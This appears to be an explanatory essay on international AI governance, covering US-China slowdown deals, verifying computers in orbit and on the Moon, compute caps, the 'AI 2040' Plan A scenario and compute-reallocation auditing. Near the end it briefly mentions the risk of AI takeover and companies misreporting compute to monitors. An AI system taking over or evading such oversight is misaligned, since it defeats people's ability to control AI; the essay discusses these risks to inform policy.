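In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in building industry, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. They also argue that having twice a rival's GDP could bring the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

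Binder's model of the American economy shows how this could happen. An authoritarian government can hold down consumption and put more output into new factories. With half-year construction lags, an economy that invests as much as is useful doubles its electricity output twice in 6 years, while one that invests 30% of its output takes 8.5 years. The first economy could therefore start two years later and still finish its second doubling about six months earlier.

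That comparison assumes equal starting points and equally good AI. China, the most likely authoritarian competitor, gets less than 10% of new AI compute, according to Dwarkesh's interview with Patel. Democracies have also invested heavily in wartime, and might do so again if they felt threatened. The advantage is plausible, but it depends on how much a country invests, and its form of government doesn't determine that.

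josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, concludes that slowing down alone doesn't work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, are more hopeful about starting with American rules. They argue that Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would slow China too. This would buy some time, but less of it as Chinese companies caught up and had less to copy.

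Goldstein and Salib think China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both countries. China could respond in kind, for example by banning gallium exports to the United States again.

### Inspecting computers in orbit and on the Moon

An agreement would also have to cover computers in space. On 25 November 2026 the Trump administration authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for its orbital data centres, as Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026) reports.

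Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. American law would therefore still apply to SpaceX's satellites, but a Chinese inspector couldn't visit one in orbit to check its chips. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware before launch and then rely on monitoring devices built into it.

Counting computers in orbit would be easier than checking what they do. Governments can see rocket launches and track satellites. Generating a gigawatt in orbit would take nearly three square kilometres of solar panels, so outsiders could estimate computing power from the size and number of satellites.

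For now, governments could still limit computing in orbit. The chips come from the same fabs as those used on the ground, and the satellites might last only about five years. If governments stopped the launches, the total computing power in orbit would shrink as satellites wore out. But destroying satellites to enforce an agreement would scatter debris and could make some orbits unusable for everyone.

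Lunar factories could remove the need for most launches. The treaty requires countries to let each other visit their lunar bases, but inspectors would need a way to get there. As long as the factories imported processors from Earth, governments could still limit the factories' growth by stopping shipments. Governments would lose that control if the factories could make their own processors, which is probably decades away.

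### Proposals to cap or monitor compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems that exceed an agreed amount of compute. Several proposals since 2025 also focus on hardware because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, frontier AI needs a great deal of compute, and governments can control where chips go or require changes to their design.

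The strictest recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of fifteen articles that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a solution to a coordination problem, since no country benefits from building superhuman machines that it can't control.

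*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual approach. An international agency would begin by testing frontier models, then agree on safeguards, and only later try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on advanced chips would borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Governments would need to know that others were complying with any agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Countries might therefore allow inspectors into data centres but refuse them access to drones.

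A fixed cap on training compute also becomes less effective as software improves. At recent rates of improvement, a model trained at the cap two years after the cap was set could match one that would originally have needed 12 to 100 times as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into more efficient methods, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

*AI 2040* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI companies publish their research, and countries trade compute permits, which limit compute growth to one doubling a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

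Under the plan, compute would double every year and so grow tenfold in a little over three years. If the deal then collapsed, the race to superintelligence would resume with the extra hardware and go much faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would let either country cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, for example, it might gain from destroying both countries' data centres. The objection is serious because leaders would be accepting a definite new threat in return for protection from a risk they may not believe in.

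Some critics fear that limits on chips would lead to surveillance of ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disagrees, but acknowledges that Plan A might have to cap or redesign consumer chips if their output approached twice today's level. Output would double in about a year if consumer electronics grew as fast as the rest of Plan A's economy.

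A less ambitious proposal would limit how companies use their chips but not the number of chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing and publish a breakdown every two weeks for outside auditors to check. Companies would then move compute from making AI more capable to safety research and serving customers. In a blog post on the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

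The growth of compute helps explain why the delay is so short. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% reduces the compute for this research more than fourfold, but if the company's total compute triples every year, the research will have as much compute as before the cut after about 16 months.

Dean and Larsen say their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. They think the plan would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the extra year to negotiate something stronger.

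Support for slowing AI development has grown within the industry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. According to Goldstein and Salib, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI later called for a slowdown too. In a poll that josefely cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

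The American government has so far chosen a voluntary safety pact and more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, September 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.
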